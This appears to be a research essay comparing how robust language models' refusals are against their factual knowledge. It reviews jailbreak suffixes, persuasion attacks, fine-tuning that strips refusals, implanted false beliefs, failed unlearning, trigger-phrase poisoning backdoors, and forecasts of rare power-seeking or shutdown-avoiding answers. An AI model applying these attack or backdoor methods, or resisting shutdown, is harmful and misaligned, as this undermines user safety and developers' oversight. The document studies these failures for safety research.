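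The attack may measure values more than knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model backed its false answer with a convincing and dangerous explanation. Under the strongest instruction, GPT-4o did this for 85% of the questions on machinery but only 32% of those on self-harm. Claude 3.7 did it for over 99% and 66%, respectively. The models are unlikely to know facts about self-harm so much more firmly than facts about machinery, so they were probably less willing to lie about self-harm. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper's two measures conflict. For the milder request, the paper reports both that Gemini 1.5 gave the right answer 45% of the time and that the attack succeeded at least 88% of the time in every style.

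Their gibberish attack is a better test of knowledge because a suffix need not contain a readable instruction to lie. They adapted GCG, a method that searches for strings that overcome a model's refusals, to find strings that reverse a factual answer. The best single suffix worked on 61% of the questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Qwen 2.5 7B. At least one of several suffixes worked on 95% and 97% of the questions, respectively. Three independent tries at the single-suffix rates would give 94% and 96%, so the extra chances alone could explain the increase.

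Both models are small, and the attacker had access to their weights. Still, an attack built to break refusals also works on facts with a different target. To find out whether facts or refusals fail first, researchers would need to run the same search, with the same number of steps, against these models' refusals.

### Having a fact and expressing it

A model can have a fact without expressing it in its output, just as a hostage who reads out a false statement still knows the truth. Having a fact here means that something inside the model tracks the truth and is available for use. JailFlip's strongest prompt shows that an attacker can control what a model expresses, but it doesn't show which facts the model has.

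The simplest check, removing the attack and asking again, is too lenient to be useful because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Any model will recover its facts in a fresh conversation, and a jailbroken model will recover its refusals too. A harder test is to examine the model's activations while it is giving the false answer. Researchers do this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some piece of information from the activations.

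*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) applied probes to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B while the models judged factual statements under truthful, deceptive and neutral instructions. Under all three, a probe could predict the model's answer from activations around the middle of the network. A model that lies on instruction gives the opposite of the true answer, so anyone who knows the instruction can recover the truth from the probe's prediction. The paper concludes that the model's factual signal survives deceptive instructions.

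Probes are easy to misread, however. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a task in which a model should tell a secret to an ally and its opposite to a rival. If researchers train a probe only on honest cases, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so the probe could be detecting either one. On deceptive cases, its scores for detecting the two must add up to 1, because the two answers are then opposites. A truth score of 0.2, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, may only mean that the probe detects the required answer, with a score of 0.8, and not that the model has lost or hidden the fact.

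There is also some evidence from cases where the model makes a mistake without being told to. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could often read the correct result of a sum from a model that was about to output a wrong one. The probe works well only in the deeper layers, which suggests that it isn't simply adding the two numbers in the question, because it should then work wherever those numbers are readable. The paper still does not claim that the model holds a clean representation of the right answer. Even a clean representation might have no influence on what the model does, and it would then be weak evidence that the model knows the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) investigates this possibility for models instructed to deceive.

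A model that lies on instruction seems to still hold the correct fact while lying, but one persuaded of a false claim may lose that fact for the rest of the conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model's assertion changed another model's internal reading of whether a statement was true. In the paper's own dialogues with Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model ended up keeping.

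If a model can keep a fact while denying it, it might also keep a value while acting against it. To test this in a jailbroken model, researchers could look for signs that the tendency to refuse is still active but outweighed by the prompt. The model might leave out the crucial step of a recipe, add warnings nobody asked for, or refuse the next request in the same conversation. Researchers could also check whether strengthening the activations associated with refusal restores it more easily than in a model that never had the value. Probing whether the model still recognizes the request as harmful would not be enough, because that tests knowledge about values, and a model could recognize harm while being indifferent to it.

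Even someone who cares about what a model has, and not only what it does, needs to know how hard the attacker had to push, because the credit either kind of survival deserves depends on that. We would excuse a bank clerk for opening the safe at gunpoint, but not for opening it because a customer asked in the past tense. It would also be inconsistent to score values by output and then excuse false answers because the truth was still readable inside the model.

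### What a jailbreak does to accuracy

Another group of experiments attacks a model's values and then measures its knowledge. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, the researchers wanted questions that a model would refuse but that had answers they could check. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then jailbroke them with eight kinds of attack. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's ordinary safety training led it to refuse. The tax is the share of its original accuracy that the model loses:

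$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

$A_{\text{original}}$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the topic, and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak.

The attacks reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 94% of grade-school problems. An attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, removed 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. Many-shot prompts and retraining barely reduced accuracy, so refusal training had not damaged the model's knowledge. An attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy, and larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

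More recent results from Anthropic give less reason to hope that jailbroken models will be incompetent. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models answering science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7% on average, and only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Much of the weaker models' loss comes from failing to decode the question, because most of the 28 jailbreaks hide it in a cipher. Across all the models, accuracy fell more on questions that need a lot of reasoning (21.8% on one graduate-level set) than on those that mainly need recall (12.0% on a biology set).

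These results confirm that a model can lose its refusals and keep its skills, but they don't show which is more robust, because nobody tried to make the models get the science wrong. Zhu and colleagues even gave each jailbreak the best of ten ways of asking. The missing half of the experiment would attack the model's factual answers and measure how many refusals it loses. For example, someone could take the suffixes that reversed Llama's factual answers, append them to harmful requests, and count how many requests the model still declines.

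### Arguments against right answers

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, used the same attack on questions from 57 subjects, from algebra to ethics. They had a model write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked a model the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again. The prompt contained no complaint from a user, so any change of answer came from the argument or from the mere suggestion that another option was right.

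The seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Averaged over the models, the rate was highest for the subject "moral disputes" (80.8%) and lowest for elementary mathematics (20.9%).

This is only an indirect comparison of values with facts, although values seem to fare much worse in it. Many of the questions on moral disputes ask what a particular philosopher argued, so they test knowledge about ethics, and answering a quiz question about morality is not the same as acting on a value. The other subjects with high rates include security studies (80.6%), professional law (74.7%), virology (69.2%) and a set called global facts (62.6%). Nikeghbal and colleagues suspect that the rates differ because some answers are easier to verify than others. A model can redo a sum and see that the argument is wrong, but it can't check a claim about an epidemic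 that way. This resembles the ambiguity explanation for the OpenAI results, although a fact about a virus can be hard to verify without being ambiguous.

Luck may also play a part. If a model scores 60% on four-option questions and guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, 22% of its right answers are lucky guesses, which it has no basis for defending. Harder subjects produce more lucky guesses. These can't account for a gap of 60 points, but they do inflate it.

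The study also has no human comparison. People would surely change their minds more often about moral disputes than about 7 times 8, and often they would be right to. Without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the 80.8% is a fault. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which had helped o1 with arithmetic.

A side result concerns how knowledge relates to values. Refusing to argue for a falsehood and resisting one are evidently separate traits, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write 41% of the misleading arguments, more than any other model, yet it was misled by almost all of those it read. GPT-5.1 wrote nearly every argument and was misled by far fewer.

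### A clean matched test

None of these studies tests knowledge and values with the same attacker, the same limits on that attacker and the same scoring. Such a test could use an agent that pays invoices for a company. The agent must add up the items correctly and never pay without a manager's approval. The attacker is a dishonest supplier who controls only the notes field of the invoice. The supplier wins the knowledge version if the agent pays 42 instead of the correct total of 57, and the value version if it pays 57 without approval.

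This pairing solves several problems. The payment record shows whether the attacker succeeded, so the judge makes the same negligible number of mistakes on both tests. The supplier has no authority over the total or over approvals, so nothing in the notes field can make a wrong payment correct. The false claims that the total is 42 and that the manager has approved come from the same unreliable source, so neither failure is more excusable. The tester still has to make the two targets equally narrow, because getting any wrong total is much easier than getting exactly 42.

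Before the attack, the tester should confirm that the model passes each item. If it handles an invoice correctly 300 times in a row, its failure rate on that invoice is below 1% with 95% confidence. The tester should not also match items by how certain the model is about each, because that certainty is part of what makes an answer or a refusal robust.

Equal attack budgets are easier to arrange than equal preparation. People have spent years improving attacks on refusals and far less time on attacks that make a model add wrongly, so a standard attack would start with an advantage against values. A program that learns from scratch on each task, like the one that beat KataGo, would reduce this problem. The results should appear as a curve showing the success rate after one, ten, a hundred or more tries, since one subject might fail in fewer tries even if the other eventually fails more often.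 The tester would need about 390 invoices of each kind to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one, or fewer if the comparison is within pairs.

As a human control, experienced clerks would process the same invoices with the same notes, and other people would judge whether each note changes the right payment. If many careful clerks also pay without approval after reading a certain note, the company's rule is probably unclear, and the model's failure shows little about its values. Notes that regularly fool the model but not the clerks would reveal a weakness in the model.

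The tester can then vary clarity separately from subject. Some invoices would contain a discount that one could read in two ways, and some rules would require approval only for "unusual" payments. The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation for the usual gap | Prediction for the matched test |
|---|---|
| Learned values are less robust in themselves | The approval rule fails after fewer tries than the sums, whether the items are clear or unclear |
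| Different scoring rules create the gap | The sums and the approval rule fail at about the same rate throughout |
| Values are usually more ambiguous than facts | Unclear items fail sooner than clear ones, with little difference between sums and approvals |
| Training covers values in fewer situations than facts | Whatever the model learned in fewer situations fails sooner, whether it is a fact or a rule |

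The OpenAI results and *Who Flips?* fit the third explanation best, though neither had a clean test of values. The first and last explanations are hard to separate using sums and approvals, because a model has trained on far more arithmetic than approval rules. To separate them, researchers could teach the model invented facts and invented rules, such as the name of a fictional town's mayor and a ban on revealing the name of its treasurer, with the same number of examples in the same range of wordings. If the same attacker still got the model to break the ban sooner than to misname the mayor, narrow training could not be the reason.

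## The comparison when the attacker can retrain the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, instead of looking for a clever prompt. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service for models whose weights they keep secret. An attacker with no access to the model may still be able to slip documents into a developer's training data. The usual contrast between values and knowledge looks even starker with retraining than with prompts, but the comparison uses results from two different operations. Fine-tuning on ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals, while researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge keep finding that it is still there.

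### Suppressing, overwriting and deleting

Suppressing a behaviour stops the model from showing it but leaves whatever produced it in the weights. Overwriting trains the model to do the opposite. Deleting removes whatever produced the behaviour, so that the model is like one that never learned it. A pianist who stops playing has suppressed a skill, and one who practises a piece with the wrong notes has overwritten the right ones, but deleting the ability to play would take something like a brain injury.

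*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes performance on a task as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", roughly the model's readiness to apply that knowledge to the task. Losing either one lowers the score, so, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) warns, accuracy at a single point in training can't show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden. Researchers usually find out by training the model a little more and watching how quickly the behaviour returns.

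Removing refusals means either suppressing or overwriting them. Fine-tuning on harmful requests with helpful answers overwrites refusals, because it trains the model to comply. Fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes suppresses them by accident. Neither is meant to remove the model's knowledge of what is harmful. "Removing knowledge" usually means unlearning, which is supposed to leave a model as if it had never seen certain material. Researchers count unlearning as a failure if they can bring the material back, and most removals of refusals would also fail if judged by whether the refusals can be brought back.

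### Harmless training

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a matched test. The researchers took models that refused nearly every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that the models granted rose from about zero to as much as 85.7%. As a control, the researchers trained a model on SciQ, a set of science questions, then fine-tuned it on 100 examples. Its accuracy on SciQ fell by only about 10%.

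The measurement objection is weak here, because both scores come from plain questions and nobody searched for a prompt that would work. Random training examples also did about as much harm as those chosen for conflicting with safety training, so the damage didn't depend on picking the worst ones. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because the 85.7% is the highest result across several models and datasets, while the 10% comes from a single control.

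Guo and colleagues think refusals are fragile because safety training mostly teaches a route. Pretraining has already given the model internal representations of harmful content, and safety training connects them to a refusal near the output. To see what fine-tuning did to this connection, they measured how sensitive each part of the network was:

$$A=\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big)^2$$

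Here $\theta$ is the weights in one part of the network, and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives the target reply $y_i$ to the input $x_i$. The target is a refusal in one case and a correct science answer in the other. $A$ is large if a small step in the worst direction $v$ sharply changes the log-probabilities of these replies. In one part of the last layer, the 100 examples multiplied $A$ by 11.2 for refusals but only by 1.2 for science answers. Safety training had earlier lowered $A$ for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers, so these ratios don't show that refusals ended up more sensitive than science answers.

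The better evidence for the route is that the refusal signal persisted. When Guo and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of the model predicted different words, the scores for refusal words still rose through the network, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended up higher.

Ordinary fine-tuning can do much less damage than this. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write database queries raised the share of harmful requests it granted from zero to 12.4%. Again, the model's knowledge hardly changed. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 86.45% to 86.40%.

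However, harmless examples test a model's refusals more than its knowledge. A hundred of them all show the model doing what the user asks, so training on them discourages refusing but has little effect on most facts the model knows. An equal test of knowledge would need training data that discourage right answers about as gently as these examples discourage refusing.

Random changes to the weights avoid this problem because they have no particular direction. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, added growing amounts of random noise to three models and tested their refusals, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Each ability stayed steady up to some amount of noise and then collapsed. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, refusals lasted about as long as general knowledge, and coding failed sooner. In a Mistral model,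 refusals failed well before general knowledge. (A model that noise has reduced to gibberish no longer refuses, but it isn't helping anyone either.)

When the weights were changed in the worst direction found, all four abilities collapsed at the smallest step plotted. The average-case result depends on the model, and the worst-case result is too severe to rank the abilities.

### Undoing refusals and implanting a falsehood

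The figure usually cited for overwriting comes from Qi and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%, according to Chen and colleagues' summary. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful requests it granted rose from 1.5% to 95.5%. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) notes that models attacked in this way generally keep their other abilities.

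The equivalent for knowledge is to make a model believe something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented articles, textbooks and other documents, all written as if a false claim were true. One such claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model typically came to believe the claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens (word pieces) each, and the main experiments used 40,000.

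Most of these implanted beliefs affected the model's behavior on related tasks and were hard to dislodge. The model used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven, and its false belief also affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Telling a model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, weakened the beliefs only slightly. When another model pointed out contradictions in a debate, the model with the false belief often tried to persuade its opponent that the belief was true. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference. Probes that normally separate true statements from false ones mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false.

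Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were shallower. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A stricter kind of probe, tested on a smaller model, could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones.

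On these figures, implanting one false belief takes between 20 and 1,000 times as many training items as removing refusals. That overstates the difference, because Slocum and colleagues required their model to apply the falsehood in new settings and defend it, whereas removing refusals counts as a success if the model grants harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that a fixed refusal-style prefix, with no further training, could halve the rate of harmful compliance. A false belief that was this easy to weaken would have scored badly on Slocum and colleagues' tests. In a comparable test for values, researchers would tell the fine-tuned model that someone had trained it to behave badly, argue with it over several turns, and count how often it still gave harmful help.

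The two targets also differ in how far they go against the model's earlier training. Removing refusals pushes a model back towards what it did before safety training, while the cake claim contradicts the text it was trained on. This kind of difference matters even among facts, since Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the model gave the false answer beforehand explained about 60% of the variation in most of their measures of success.

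The difference in breadth favours the other side of the comparison, because Qi and colleagues' ten examples changed the model's response to many kinds of harmful request, while thousands of documents changed one fact and its consequences. A general habit, such as giving true answers, would be a better match for refusing. None of these studies measured how many examples it takes to make a model answer many kinds of factual question wrongly.

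### What comes back after deletion

Unlearning rarely deletes knowledge from a model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied one common unlearning method to Yi-6B, a small open model. Its accuracy on the material it was supposed to forget fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of training on the same material brought its accuracy back to about 77%.

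A model that regains knowledge after retraining could simply be learning the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled that out by retraining the model on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then testing it on others that can't be inferred from them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. The retraining could not have taught it the tested facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

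Training on unrelated data can also restore removed knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that it restored performance almost completely for two unlearning methods. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), the researchers trained a model only to repair its general ability to answer questions, and were surprised that its knowledge of the removed news articles came back too. The form of the training data seems to matter more than the topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that questions in the same format about different people or things brought removed information back, while material about the same people or things in a different format did not.

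Xu and colleagues mostly saw permanent loss when repeated unlearning had ruined the whole model. They found one case in which a model seemed to permanently lose only the intended material.

Retraining restores refusals at least as easily as it restores facts. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model so that it granted 95.5% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on a single refusal, to a question about bypassing security checks, and the rate fell to zero. For a Qwen model the rate fell from 98.8% to 10.0%, and for a Mistral model from 98.5% to 16.4%. The models' other abilities barely changed. These results are a best case, however, because an algorithm selected the example from 256 candidates.

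The quick recovery doesn't establish that the value had been there all along. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for that conclusion, since it found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests has little effect on its internal judgement that they are harmful, but that judgement is knowledge rather than a value. The single example could also have taught the models to refuse anew, because a model can learn from one refusal to decline other harmful requests, even though it can't learn one virus's genome from another's. All three repaired models refused more often than they had before the attack, so the example must have done more than restore what was lost. A control test would use the same example on a model that never had safety training. If that model then refused just as reliably, the quick recovery would be no evidence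 that anything had survived.

Unrelated training therefore brings back removed knowledge but makes refusals disappear. The underlying change looks much the same in both cases. Unlearning and safety training both come late, and both teach a model to withhold something it could produce. A little ordinary training on answering questions undoes either one. If this is right, the popular contrast counts one weakness twice, because the return of knowledge and the loss of refusals both show that late training to withhold something is fragile.

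### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied an attacker who can only add documents to the training data. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed in documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. One hundred of these documents were too few to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250, models of every size did so and otherwise behaved normally, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

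The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned during fine-tuning to grant harmful requests that came with a trigger. Only this last test involved values, and no test involved a false belief.

The clean text did not mention the trigger, so nothing in it contradicted the poison. The result therefore doesn't show that a large volume of good training offers no protection. A false claim about the boiling point of water would conflict with many true ones, and Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that which claim a model learns depends partly on how often each appears. The fine-tuning test has the same gap, because Souly and colleagues increased the harmless data a hundredfold but kept the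 number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. They also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and further clean training slowly weakened the language switch.

### How much the volume of training could explain

| Operation | Target | Budget | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppression** | Refusals | 100 harmless examples | Harmful requests granted rise from about 0% to as much as 85.7% | Guo and colleagues |
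| **Suppression** | Answers to science questions | 100 harmless examples | Accuracy falls by about 10% | Guo and colleagues |
| **Overwriting** | Refusals | 100 harmful examples | Harmful requests granted rise from 1.5% to 95.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| **Overwriting** | One fact | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | The false belief takes hold, and is usually deep if plausible | Slocum and colleagues |
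| **Overwriting** | Truthful answers in general | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| **Deletion** | Facts | Existing unlearning methods | Training on other removed facts restores 88% of the accuracy | Deeb and Roger |
| **Deletion** | Whatever underlies refusals | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| **Poisoned pretraining** | Normal text after a trigger | 250 documents | Gibberish at every model size tested | Souly and colleagues |
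| **Poisoned pretraining** | A fact or a value | Not measured | Not measured | None |

Only the first two rows match closely, and they show that refusals are much easier to suppress by accident than scientific knowledge is. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to account for this, whatever the cause.

The volume of training could explain much of the difference, and possibly all of it. One of the safety training sets that Guo and colleagues used had 10,000 examples, while a model's knowledge of science comes mostly from pretraining on billions of words. Facts a model was trained on less also seem easier to remove or replace. Slocum and colleagues needed fewer documents to teach a model falsehoods that contradicted little of what it knew, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning works better on facts from a late round of fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. In two of Chen and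 colleagues' three models, coding ability, which is not a value, declined before refusals did. No study held the volume of training equal, so we can't say how much of the difference it explains.

Researchers could teach a model the invented facts and rules proposed for the matched test at the same stage, then fine-tune it on 100 harmless examples and count how many facts and how many rules it lost. Some of the rules should require the model to do something, such as adding a warning to every reply about a fictional town, instead of refusing. If the model lost only the rules that call for refusal, the cause would be that the harmless examples trained it to comply, rather than a general weakness in its values.

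## Where the inputs that make a model fail come from

An input that makes a model fail matters in practice only if the model encounters it, which could happen in four ways. The input may come up by chance over a very large number of uses, a human attacker may look for it, another AI system may look for it, or the model may come upon it during its own search for a plan.

### Chance over many uses

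A failure with a probability of one in a billion per use has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a billion uses. At one in a trillion, the chance is 0.1%. Both rates matter for popular models, which get billions of requests a day according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers. At one billion requests a day, the one-in-a-billion failure would happen about once a day and the one-in-a-trillion failure about once every three years.

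Ordinary tests can't detect such rates, whether they use sums or harmful requests. A model that handles 1,000 requests without failing could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion requests without a failure.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. A request that a model always refused during the test still has some probability of getting a forbidden reply. A tester can calculate the probability of a particular reply from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word piece, without waiting for the reply to appear.

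They then extrapolate from the most dangerous requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of failure that only one request in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the figure for the worst of $n$ requests. Their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

and it estimates the constants $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Ten times as many requests halved the exponent, so the formula halves it again with each further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 requests should then fail 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 10% of the time.

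To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the requests and not just the worst, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The new method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

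The researchers also studied behaviour that no user was trying to cause. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by only 0.06 orders of magnitude. The error rose to 0.19 in the cases that matter most, where the bad option had never been the more likely choice during the test. A model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

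These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion would take six. The test requests also came from the same source as the ones being forecast. A developer whose users start asking for different things, or adapt to the model's refusals, can't rely on the same curve.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies a simplified version of the problem. Wu and Hilton fed random strings to very small language models and estimated how often a particular word piece would be the model's top choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings to find the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

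Their most accurate methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common than it is under the real distribution $p$, then corrects for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes a failure}]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise. If $q$ makes the failing inputs a million times more likely than usual, each failure counts as a millionth of one. A tester who sees failures in 1% of the samples therefore estimates the true rate at one in 100 million. One of the methods finds its inputs with a version of GCG, the gibberish-suffix attack. So a tester can also use a jailbreak search to estimate how often a failure would happen by chance, if they can calculate how likely each input was to begin with. Reported attack success rates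 don't include this correction.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for inputs that cause it. It records the model's activations on 65,536 ordinary strings, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This yields about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare output. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. However, it could work where no search can. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. The probability of a given code is easy to estimate even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

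A later study, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. The pairing method tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages, as when nine steps with a one in ten chance each lead to a one in a billion event. It usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, while the pairing method could do better when underestimates were treated as much worse. Someone worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends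 to overestimate. These results all concern single word pieces from tiny models, and estimating how often an agent would sabotage a project is a very different task.

These methods work for any output a tester can define, including a wrong answer to a factual question. A tester could compare rare failures of knowledge with rare failures of values without using an attacker, by running the same forecast on false answers and on help the model is forbidden to give.

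### Being optimized against

We can infer little about how soon an attacker would find a failure from how often it happens by chance. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by trying the wrong inputs.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, draws a related distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Sometimes we should expect the worst because something is optimizing against us. At other times nothing is, but most possible outcomes are bad, so a process that selects among them without regard to how good they are will probably produce a bad one. In the first case it matters whether a failure exists and can be found, and in the second it matters how common failures are.

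Shlegeris's main example is the training of a powerful AI. If the trained system is hostile, it will look for any gap in its developers' checks, so closing most of the gaps achieves very little. But the training procedure isn't hostile. If half of the systems it might produce were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one, and a few dangerous possibilities would hardly matter. He admits that he confused the two cases until shortly before he wrote the essay.

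How to answer the complaint that a failure is far-fetched depends on whether an optimizer is searching for inputs that make the model fail. If one is, the failure's rarity is reassuring only if the failure is also too hard to find. If not, the complaint is a fair challenge, and the two sides should argue about how common the failure is.

Shlegeris also lists reasons to prepare for bad cases without expecting them. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, because a method that is secure under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. People may work on unusually bad scenarios because their help would make the most difference there. And a plan may face a hundred separate dangers that are each unlikely but add up to a significant risk.

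Applied to tests of language models, the main distinction gives this:

| Test | What selects the input or change | What matters for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual quiz | A question writer who isn't reacting to the model | How common failures are |
| Plain harmful requests, one try each | A question writer who isn't reacting to the model | How common failures are |
| The same request, repeated hundreds of times | Chance | How common failures are, even if the tester counts only whether one occurred |
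| Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples | Training that isn't aimed at refusals | How common damaging changes are |
| GCG, adaptive rewording and expert jailbreaking | An attacker who learns from earlier tries | Whether a failure exists within the attacker's reach |
| Games against the program that beat KataGo | An opponent trained to win | Whether a failure exists within the attacker's reach |
| Hacking challenges in which agents break the rules | The agent's own search for a solution | Depends on how the agent searches |

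Many more people have a motive to get forbidden help from a chatbot than to make it add wrongly, so a company could sensibly spend more on attacking its model's refusals than its arithmetic. That difference in motive would exist even if the arithmetic were easier to break. Motives also change when a model pays invoices or ranks products, because somebody then profits from its factual mistakes.

### Another AI system as the attacker

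An AI attacker may be a program built to find jailbreaks, like those that Nasr and colleagues used, or a system that another model is supposed to train or check. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, calls the system being trained or checked the main system and the other model the "helper." The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if it is trained toward a goal that is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool that only inspects the main system's internals. The main system's ability matters too, including how much computing it can put into finding an exploit.

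A reward model supplies the signal used to train the main system. If it overrates some kind of bad reply and the main system happens to produce one, training will favour that reply, even if the main system isn't trying to deceive anyone. This happens in the same way whether the reward model's mistake is one of knowledge, such as rating a confident falsehood as accurate, or one of values, such as approving a cruel reply.

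Human reviewers can be in the same position. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking a hostile AI's proposals for hidden tricks, and expects the AI to find one that they miss. He doesn't find it reassuring that only a small fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, because the AI isn't choosing actions at random.

### A planner's search as an attack on its own values

Even without an outside attacker, a system could itself find the inputs that make it fail. The argument starts from Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code, which made line counts an even worse measure of their productivity. The entry applies the law to AI systems whose goal, $U$, only approximates what people value, $V$. An agent that searches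 for the highest $U$ will tend to find cases where $U$ is much higher than $V$, even without any intent to cheat.

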